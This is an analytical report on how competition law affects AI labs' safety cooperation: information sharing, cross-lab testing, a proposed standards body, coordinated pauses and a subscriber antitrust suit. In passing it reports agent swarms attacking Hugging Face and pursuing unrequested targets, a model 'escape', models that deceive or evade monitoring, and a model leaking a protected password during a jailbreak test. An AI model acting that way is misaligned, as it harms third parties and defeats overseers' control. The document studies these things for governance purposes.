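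The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' other cooperation, such as agreeing on the shape of the AdBlue filler neck, which helped drivers and didn't stop any company from building a cleaner car. Similarly, AI labs should be able to agree on how to measure whether a model helps with weapons, and on a minimum score, if each remains free to hold itself to a better score and advertise that. The danger is in agreeing on how much safety is enough, because a lab that had planned to do more will then be tempted to stop there.

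The American smog case began in the 1950s, when the main US carmakers said they would work together on Los Angeles's severe smog. In 1955 they agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charging royalties. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had used the joint programme to avoid competing on pollution controls and to delay fitting them to new cars.

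The companies settled the civil suit that autumn without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. The settlement prohibited them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls, restricted their exchange of confidential research and required them to license the relevant patents to others free of charge. Because there was no trial, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

Of the two cases, this one is closer to AI safety, because the pollution harmed everyone who breathed the air. Drivers had little reason to pay more for cleaner exhaust, so competition might not have produced it quickly even without the agreement. But the agreement could have delayed it further. If each company had to give its rivals any device it invented, none could gain a lead by inventing one, and all could tell California that no device was ready.

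Labs that share every safety method face a mild version of the same problem. Askell and colleagues expected joint research to help careful labs keep up, which seems right for methods that already exist. But labs might invent fewer new methods if safety could never give any of them an advantage. The sensible precaution is to leave every lab free to adopt a method early and publish its findings, as the joint programme in Detroit was supposed to do.

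### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. By March 2025 all six had signed an information-sharing agreement, which the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as the first of its kind. The Forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers.

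The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information. The first is weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The second is threats (attempts by outsiders to break into or manipulate a model). The third is "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes. These include repairing their own systems, improving safety tests and generating training data that closes known safety gaps. Release dates, prices and computing costs are not among the three categories. Under the agreement, the researcher at Lab A in the example above could send the disguised question and explain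 why it works, but would have no obvious basis for mentioning the delay.

Capabilities of concern are the most delicate category. If a lab told its rivals that its newest model could now plan a cyberattack by itself, it would warn them of a danger but also reveal how far its research had got. The limits on use help, but an engineer who has read such a warning will still know it when she plans her next project.

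The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. The antitrust protection has to come mainly from the arrangements' narrow scope. The Forum belongs to its members and exists partly to pass information between them, so it would probably not count under EU law as the independent third party that Hua and Belfield had in mind.

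The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared jailbreak collections, security weaknesses and improved safety procedures. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on requests that could serve either research or an attack. It says the sharing led to concrete improvements in members' models, but it gives no example of a flaw that one lab reported and another fixed, and no figures for how much anyone shared. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of jailbreaks would help attackers. But a total would reveal little, and without one it is hard to tell whether members exchange warnings every day or a few times a year.

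The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a March 2025 proposal to sort the results of tests of whether AI could help somebody misuse biology into three tiers: results to publish, results to share only with trusted experts, and results to keep private. The report also covers an emerging consensus, which the Forum described two months later, on the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for further tests or stronger safeguards. A common threshold is useful, and probably lawful if it is only advisory. It would start to resemble the diesel case if members promised one another not to add safeguards before their models reached it.

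Membership could itself become a legal problem. If the shared warnings make members' models noticeably safer, labs outside the Forum and their users will be at a disadvantage. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies, which would help both those labs and their users, but would also mean that more people could leak a jailbreak.

### Two labs test each other's models

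In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Both relaxed some external safeguards, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and left out o3-pro for reasons related to its testing tools, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*.

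In one test, OpenAI gave each model a password to protect and then tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 got perfect scores on the main version. In a separate example, Opus 4 recognised the trick but printed the password while explaining that it should reveal nothing.

The wider results were mixed. The Claude models were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. When asked factual questions designed to provoke mistakes, they refused up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more errors. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily than o3, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

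OpenAI warned against using the results to rank the models. For example, the Claude models did best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but OpenAI's testers had originally devised those attacks against OpenAI's own models. An attack that works on one model may miss the weak points of another.

The exercise fits Hua and Belfield's advice closely. It covered models already on sale, and the two labs published their findings, so customers could see them too. Neither lab had to hand over its tests or explain how it had trained its models. If anything, the results probably increased competition, since they publicly identified things that each company's rival did better.

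OpenAI and Anthropic withheld the models that mattered most to their competition. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, before publishing the results, and Anthropic's tests didn't cover it. The tested models had already been released, so a dangerous fault in any of them would already have reached the public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the labs may have kept to released models because they feared regulators. This is possible, but neither company has said so. A simpler explanation is that a lab wouldn't want its closest competitor examining its next product, even if competition law didn't exist.

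Around 1 August, before the test results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the cutoff was unrelated to the tests. Cooperation that either company can end over an unrelated dispute is a weak basis for trust, especially between competitors, who have many things to dispute.

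OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal to stress-test each other's AI even before OpenAI's security accidents of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Testing unreleased models would do far more for safety than the 2025 exercise did, because a lab could still fix a fault or hold the model back. But it would also show each lab what the other was about to sell. An outside evaluator could avoid most of this problem by running both labs' tests and giving each lab only the results for its own model, if the labs trusted the evaluator with their unreleased work.

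### A standards body for the leading labs

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies took FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers, as their model. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hope to launch it by early 2027 (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

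The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The certification work is already late, because the dates agreed with the White House in December require the labs to hire auditors by the end of 2026, possibly before anyone can certify them.

The founders of the proposed safety body haven't decided whether it should also test models itself, which a Commerce Department centre now does in part. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Li's Chinese account of The Information's reporting, adds that the founders don't expect the first evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open-source models, which anyone can download. The standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the body will become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-source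 developers with no part in writing the rules.

That worry is well founded under the four conditions for standards. The three companies would help decide which models count as "frontier" and what a developer must do to sell one safely. If large customers or insurers began to insist on a certificate, the standard would no longer be voluntary in practice, and a developer that couldn't get certified would have a strong complaint. Hua and Belfield propose admitting members by objective rules that apply equally to everyone. Letting outsiders vote on the tests before the founders have settled them would also help.

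Leaving Meta out creates the opposite problem, because a capable lab outside the standard keeps up the pressure on the labs inside it. American law requires brokers to join FINRA, but a private body can't force labs to join. Its founders also haven't said what it could do to a member that broke the rules. A body that could only publish advice would be fairly safe under competition law, but a lab in a hurry could ignore it. Labs would take the body more seriously if it could block a release, but then a group of competitors would control when each of them could sell a new model.

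Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in an interview that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need an antitrust exemption for this kind of coordination, which he compared to safety work among airlines (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). He is probably right about common tests and accident reports, provided the procedure is open. Amodei had said a few days earlier that labs would need a waiver to coordinate on pace. The two statements are compatible because labs that share a test can still each decide when to launch.

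## Agreements to slow down or pause development

In a coordinated slowdown, labs agree with one another to delay, limit or pause the development or release of more capable systems, so each gives up some of its freedom to decide when to launch.

Agreements to slow down or pause development are the hardest case for competition law, because the delay that reduces competition is the purpose of the agreement and cannot be removed. In most other safety cooperation, the loss of competition is a side effect that careful lawyers can reduce, for instance by taking the release date out of a warning about a flaw. An agreement to delay also looks a lot like a limit on output, since the sellers together hold back something that customers would buy.

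### Four designs

| Design | What each lab does | Legal exposure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing alone | Stops or slows for its own reasons | Very low | Rivals may keep going |
| Matching conditional promises | Announces that it will slow down if its rivals do | Uncertain, and higher if the labs answer one another | Nobody checks that the others have slowed |
| Shared safety threshold | Agrees to stop when a test reveals a danger | Moderate to high, depending on who has to stop | The labs need a test they all trust |
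| Dates or capability limits | Agrees not to release anything before a date, or build anything beyond a level | Very high | It stops safe models along with dangerous ones |

OpenAI has tried pausing alone. It halted some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune reported that it was pausing training again in late September after another escape. If OpenAI made both decisions without its rivals, neither Section 1 nor Article 101 applies. But a lone pause may achieve little. The Anthropic Institute, in an essay that Felstead discusses, concedes that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation the institute thinks is missing.

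The same essay says Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. One conditional promise like this binds no other lab. But if three labs each published a promise to stop training larger models once the other two had made the same promise, the third promise would meet every condition. All three would then have to stop, just as if they had signed a contract.

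A lab can more easily promise to pause if the promise depends on its rivals committing too, because it risks nothing until they do. But this condition also makes the labs' promises hard to explain as independent decisions. A lab that keeps to a fixed limit whatever its rivals do is in a much safer legal position, but it would be pausing alone.

For a shared threshold, the most developed proposal, in Felstead's view, is one that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett made in 2023. It works as follows:

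1. Labs test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A lab whose model fails stops working on that model.
3. The other labs learn of the failure and stop developing similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of the same year called on every lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. The letter fixed the length of the pause regardless of what anyone discovered during it. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, labs pause when there is evidence of a particular danger and resume when there is progress on that danger, so they could more easily argue that they had restricted competition no longer than necessary.

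The legal difficulty is mostly in the third step, which requires other labs to stop too. Suppose Lab A's new model fails a test of whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon. If only Lab A has to stop, the rule works much like a product standard, which US courts usually judge under the rule of reason. If Labs B and C also have to stop, one company's failure keeps three products off the market, including two that may not have failed any test. Yet the scheme needs this step. Without it, Lab A would fall behind its competitors by reporting the failure honestly, which gives it a reason to test less rigorously. Lab B's similar model might well have the same dangerous ability, too.

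Felstead distinguishes versions of the scheme by how firmly the labs commit themselves. If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, there is little antitrust concern. If they sign a formal agreement, a court could condemn it per se. In an intermediate version, each lab would contract separately with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. He considers this more defensible but thinks the labs' commitments would still operate together as a coordinated restraint. US courts can find a conspiracy even when the parties signed separate contracts. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a conspiracy among five book publishers, although each had signed its own e-book contract with Apple.

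An agreement on dates is the simplest to write but the hardest to defend. The opening example, a phone call between two executives, is an agreement of this kind. A capability limit is more closely connected to safety if dangerous abilities do appear at that level, but labs that adopt one are still agreeing on how good their products may become.

### Could a court allow it?

Felstead's argument that a pause would be unlawful starts with the form of the agreement, in which direct competitors promise to stop developing and releasing products. His most original point is that the better the labs design their pause, the more evidence they create for a plaintiff, who has to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. An effective pause needs firm commitments, notice to the other labs, checks and consequences for cheating, all of which help supply that proof.

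He suggests that a court might view a pause more favourably if outsiders monitor it and a failed test triggers it. The cases discussed earlier would also help the labs a little. The labs could argue that courts have no experience with such agreements, that their threshold for pausing is a safety standard based on expert judgement, and that buyers can't assess the danger themselves. They could add that they still compete on price, on their existing models and to be first to fix the fault.

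This defence is reasonable if each lab stops only its own failing model. It is weaker if one model's failure stops every lab, and very weak for a pause on a fixed date, because the labs would have to rely on the engineers' failed argument that competition is dangerous.

The labs would still face antitrust risk if federal agencies decided not to sue, because, as Felstead points out, state attorneys general aren't bound by those decisions. Federal permission also wouldn't settle the matter in Europe, a problem Constantin (2026) raised in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* on the day the labs' leaders endorsed pacing.

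A legal duty to stop would differ from an agreement among labs, since a lab that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with anyone. The US government had already delayed models in 2026. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). But these orders came with few rules and little transparency, so they are a poor example for a planned slowdown.

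### Amodei's plan

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani) and said the world lacked the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace progress across the frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but didn't ask their employers to stop developing AI.

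Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a more concrete proposal. He gave two reasons for the timing. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had pursued targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

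He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he thought, labs could use an extra year or two to study models that do deceive and cheat. He used "pacing" to mean taking adequate time to align and safeguard models while outside evaluators confirm that a lab has done so, and he said it didn't mean halting training. His plan has three steps that differ a good deal legally.

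- **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab gives a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, the kind of ongoing access an employee has, so that it can check the lab's safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
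- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The middle step is the one that could break competition law. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a sensible answer to a collective action problem, but a plaintiff's lawyer might describe a cartel the same way.

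Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin. Three days after the essay, Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reported Altman's position that OpenAI would not wait for Congress and that pacing development did not mean stopping it. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, describes Altman's support for safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and his warning against concentrating AI power in a few hands. None of these statements included a rate of progress, a date or a model that OpenAI would hold back.

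Some readers doubted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him about the race to the bottom but noted that his concern had not led him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. A leading company may also keep its lead more easily if everyone slows down. That is a good reason not to let the leaders set the terms of a slowdown, though it doesn't make the danger less real.

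By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes laws on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic meanwhile took what Amodei described as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and alone. Acting alone while asking for legislation avoids most of the antitrust risk in the September plan, but it does less to slow any lab down until a law passes.

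### What the labs would measure

To limit progress, labs need a numerical measure of it. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the history of his company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. He proposed that labs individually adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

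In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of his post, lists them. First, loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and learns from the results. Second, a lab can shift the figure by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Third, a limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models stronger.

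Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, as oaoage reports them, illustrate the first drawback. AECI is an index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss (about) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement not to let loss fall below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Each lab also measures loss on its own code, so a limit of 0.89 would be a different restriction at OpenAI than at Anthropic. For the same reason, outsiders can compare how fast two labs are improving but can't tell which is ahead.

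Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the actual danger than loss is, but much less precise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to automated research are also getting harder to measure. A lab could at least tell when it had reached a limit on loss, whereas two honest labs might disagree about whether either had crossed a limit based on several disputed measures.

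Pachocki's proposal belongs with the matching promises. The word "individually" matters legally, as does the way the labs share their numbers. By publishing their curves, OpenAI and Anthropic gave customers and smaller rivals the same information they gave each other. According to oaoage, Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. If they did so privately, they would be exchanging recent information about their research progress.

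### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in northern California. They live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers and allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI made a horizontal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They ask for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

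According to Stan, the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" a joint slowdown. They treat Amodei's essay as the proposal and the favourable replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis the same day as the acceptance. As confirmation, they cite Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who said a few days later that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They also trace the coordination back to the staff statement in July. They do not allege a secret meeting, and they cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

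Subscribers claim that slower development makes their subscriptions worth less than they would have been under competition. Nobody has reliably estimated the loss, but it could be large. If a jury found that ten million subscribers had each lost $2 of value a month for a year, the total loss would be $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million after the damages were tripled.

The subscribers don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to the "shortcut" of replacing individual accountability with collective restraint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that private agreements among powerful companies would make it more likely that AI escapes human control. The case therefore raises the engineers' question directly. If the judge found that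 the companies had an agreement, their sincerity might not help them much.

The companies had not commented when Huamani reported the filing, and the court appears not to have ruled on the claim by early December. Based on their leaders' public statements, the companies would probably deny that they agreed on anything and say that any joint work concerned tests and standards, for which Lehane has said they need no exemption.

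### When public statements become an agreement

The Supreme Court explained in *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984) that a plaintiff must show more than similar behaviour. The plaintiff needs evidence of a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", and that evidence must tend to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently.

A plaintiff must first meet a lower standard at the start of the case. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, not merely possible. Telephone customers had accused regional companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. They quoted one chief executive's public statement that entering a neighbour's territory might earn a quick dollar but wouldn't be right. The Court still ordered the case dismissed, because each company had its own reasons to stay in its own territory.

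Courts therefore look for "plus factors", facts that would make little sense unless the companies had a deal. A typical one is that a company did something that would have hurt it if its rivals hadn't done the same. The Ninth Circuit appeals court, which covers Northern California, applied this test strictly in a 2015 case about guitar makers. The makers had adopted similar rules on advertised prices and attended the same trade association meetings, and the court held that this didn't plausibly suggest an agreement.

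The evidence in *Buist* is unusual because the rivals openly answered one another. But most of it has a plausible innocent reading.

| Statement | As evidence of an agreement | As independent conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Staff describe pressure not to slow down alone | A lab would slow down only if its rivals did | The signatories asked a government to act and couldn't commit their employers |
| Amodei proposes pacing | He made rivals an offer | He committed only Anthropic, and only to evaluators |
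| Altman, Musk and Hassabis agree | They accepted it | They endorsed an argument without promising to delay anything |
| Amodei asks for a narrow antitrust waiver | He knew the conduct was legally risky | He thought the labs couldn't yet coordinate on pace |
| Altman says OpenAI won't wait, and Lehane confirms joint work | They went ahead anyway | The work was on safety standards |

The subscribers treat the request for a waiver as a sign of guilty knowledge. It seems to be better evidence for the companies, since someone who had already made a deal would have little reason to announce that he needed permission to negotiate one. The request becomes more damaging only when combined with Altman's reply, and only if "the work" that OpenAI wouldn't wait to begin included slowing down.

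The main weakness in the subscribers' case is the lack of public evidence that the companies committed to slowing down. The subscribers can point to a proposal and favorable replies, but no company has publicly said how much slower it would go, for how long or with which model. A judge might dismiss the case for that reason. Otherwise, the subscribers could demand the companies' internal messages, including those from the weeks of joint work that Lehane described. A message in which two labs compared launch dates would be stronger evidence than all the public statements.

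An older airline case took nine years to resolve, even though the airlines won. In 2009 passengers sued Delta and AirTran, alleging that executives had used calls with investors to coordinate cuts in flights and a new fee for checked bags. A federal judge in Georgia let the case proceed in 2010. The court ruled for the airlines in 2017, finding the evidence consistent with independent decisions, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2018.

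A lab can also get into legal trouble for proposing an agreement that no other lab accepts. Section 1 requires an agreement, but a separate law lets the FTC act against a mere invitation to collude. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, of using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war, and Valassis settled. Private plaintiffs can't sue under that law, so the risk depends on how the FTC views pacing.

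### Catching a lab that cheats

If a court approved a pause, the labs could sign an enforceable contract and sue any lab that broke it, which they couldn't do if the agreement were illegal. But a lawsuit takes years. A lab that secretly trained through a six-month pause could be selling its new model long before a trial, and damages wouldn't restore the position of the labs that complied.

Somebody would have to notice quickly if a lab broke the agreement, which is the purpose of Amodei's embedded evaluators. They could read training plans, talk to staff and see what is running in the data centre. They could also tell rivals that a lab had kept its promise without revealing how its models work.

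An assessment at Anthropic suggests how difficult this will be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that might help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both organisations remained very uncertain how to combine it.

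Anthropic had a legitimate reason to redact, and hiding research details from rivals is roughly what an antitrust lawyer would advise. But a rival deciding whether to stop its own training would have to take METR's word for a judgement that METR itself wasn't sure of. That may be enough for a modest slowdown, but probably not for a long pause in which each lab stands to lose its lead.

Evaluators also can't punish anyone. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. If METR reported that a lab had broken the agreement, the other labs could complain in public or resume work, which would end the pause. The labs could write fines into the agreement, but Felstead expects a plaintiff to use such terms as evidence.

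### Labs outside the deal, including China's

The Anthropic Institute's conditions for a meaningful pause include that well-resourced labs "in multiple countries" stop on the same terms and can verify that the others have stopped. The known proposals fall well short of this. Amodei's middle step covers only democracies, and the companies in *Buist* are all American. Meta and the developers of open-source models could also continue development unless they joined.

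A pause uses up the participating labs' lead. If they are a year ahead of the best lab outside the deal and stop completely, they have at most a year before that lab catches up. In the 2013 race model, a smaller lead leaves less room for caution, so pausing now would leave the labs less room for caution later. They could take the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for without being overtaken only if outsiders were at least that far behind, or if the labs slowed down without stopping.

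This explains why he combines pacing with export controls. He says authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he wants the United States to limit China's access to technology while seeking a safety agreement with China. The two aims are compatible in the short run, because a larger lead gives American labs more time, but they may conflict later. A Chinese lab that thinks export controls are meant to keep it behind has less reason to believe that an American offer of a joint slowdown is about safety. It could also gain more than anyone by agreeing and then not slowing down.

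Verification would also be harder with China. American evaluators can inspect an American lab if the lab agrees, but the Chinese government would have to let foreigners inspect some of its most valuable computing sites, and the US government would presumably have to do the same. The September summit produced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the two governments could use to discuss an accident but not to verify that the other side's labs had stopped training.

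## Guidance, exemptions and the case against them

Labs that want to cooperate on safety without risking a lawsuit can ask the antitrust agencies what the law allows, or ask Congress to change it. Labs that do either are assuming that competition law now prevents useful cooperation. That is hard to check, because when a lab keeps quiet about a danger, outsiders can't tell whether it is following its lawyers' advice or doesn't want to help a rival.

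### How much the law deters labs

Labs have been asking for clarity for years. Felstead's 2025 paper on lab cooperation quotes Anthropic's recommendation that regulators "issue guidance on permissible AI industry safety coordination". Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also called for government action. Employees of leading developers often say off the record that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason they don't collaborate more. The Institute for Law & AI predicted in a 2024 analysis that cautious legal teams would rarely let ordinary employees of different labs work together.

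None of this is strong evidence. A company that wants legal protection has a reason to exaggerate its need for it, nobody can verify off-the-record remarks, and the 2024 analysis was a prediction. The Just Security writers had drafted a legislative proposal on the subject through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the bill they recommend. They concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

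The best evidence concerns distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model and so copies its abilities cheaply. Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. An attacker who spreads requests across several American labs might look like an ordinary customer to each, so the labs would do better to compare suspicious accounts. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. According to Just Security, he said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

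This testimony is more convincing than the general complaints. Labs lose money when somebody copies their models, so rivalry alone doesn't explain why they would avoid discussing this shared threat, though it could easily explain why they haven't agreed to slow down. The members of Meserole's organization would benefit from an exemption, so his testimony isn't neutral, but it is specific and public.

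Still, antitrust law hasn't stopped labs from cooperating. Forum members exchange jailbreaks, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and both are planning a standards body with Google, all without an exemption. Antitrust law is also unlikely to be the reason SpaceXAI hasn't joined the Forum, since six of its competitors belong.

The public record appears to contain no case brought by a US or EU authority against labs for cooperating on safety before 2026. That could mean the law tolerates such work, or that lawyers stopped anything risky before an authority noticed it. Officials have given mixed signals. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be an AI giant but warned companies about information-sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

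#### The carmakers' deal with California

The closest American example of enforcement involves car emissions. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced an agreement on emissions with California's air regulator. Its terms were looser than the federal rules then in force but stricter than those the Trump administration planned. In late August the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into whether the four companies had made an agreement among themselves. It closed the inquiry the following February without taking action.

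John Elias, a career lawyer in the antitrust division, later told a House committee that the division's leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. The department denied acting for political reasons.

The four companies had agreed with a state government to do more than federal law would soon require, yet they spent about five months under investigation. A defender of the agencies could reply that it was fair to question four competitors who had announced a joint position, and that the investigators then dropped the matter. Both views have some merit, but a lab's lawyer would probably notice that a safety agreement encouraged by one administration could prompt an inquiry under the next.

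The law therefore probably deters quick, informal contact between researchers more than it deters planned projects. A project with a budget can pay for legal review, but a researcher who has just found a flaw may decide that calling a rival lab isn't worth the paperwork.

### Routes to legal certainty

American law already offers several kinds of protection, and each leaves something exposed.

| Route | What a lab gains | What stays exposed | What the government does |
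|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan | Suits by customers, competitors and states | Reviews the plan |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | Agreements to restrict output | Receives notice of the venture |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An exemption for sharing cyber threats and defences | Other AI dangers, and any joint delay | Has to keep renewing the law |
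| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence against antitrust claims | Conduct outside the approved agreement | Sponsors, approves and monitors it |
| Agency guidelines | A general account of how the agencies judge collaboration | Private and state suits | Writes and updates them |

None of these routes protects a lab in Europe. As the last column shows, nearly every way of making cooperation between labs legally safe now starts with a request to a government. In 2019, part of the appeal of such cooperation was that labs could begin without waiting for governments.

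#### Business review letters

A lab can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. Felstead suggests that officials who want more safety work could invite such requests. The FTC similarly gives advisory opinions.

A favourable letter is useful, but it states only the department's present intentions, which can change, and it doesn't stop a subscriber from suing. Just Security adds that these procedures often take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning.

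The delay is partly the choice of the Justice Department and the FTC. In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, they promised to answer requests about public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information. They could make the same promise for AI safety. Seven days may still be too long for a flaw that criminals can already exploit, but it would be quick enough for rules like those of the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

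The department normally publishes the request along with its answer. The advantage is that customers can see what competitors have planned, but publication makes the procedure a poor fit for a plan whose details would help an attacker.

#### The research act

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint ventures that do research. Its definition of a joint venture includes theoretical analysis, testing prototypes and exchanging research information, so Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If its members notify the government, a plaintiff who wins a case against them can recover only the actual loss rather than triple that amount.

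The act also lets courts award attorneys' fees to the winning side in some cases, which may discourage weak claims. Just Security points out that notification is designed for formal arrangements, which researchers who want to compare notes about a new danger usually don't have.

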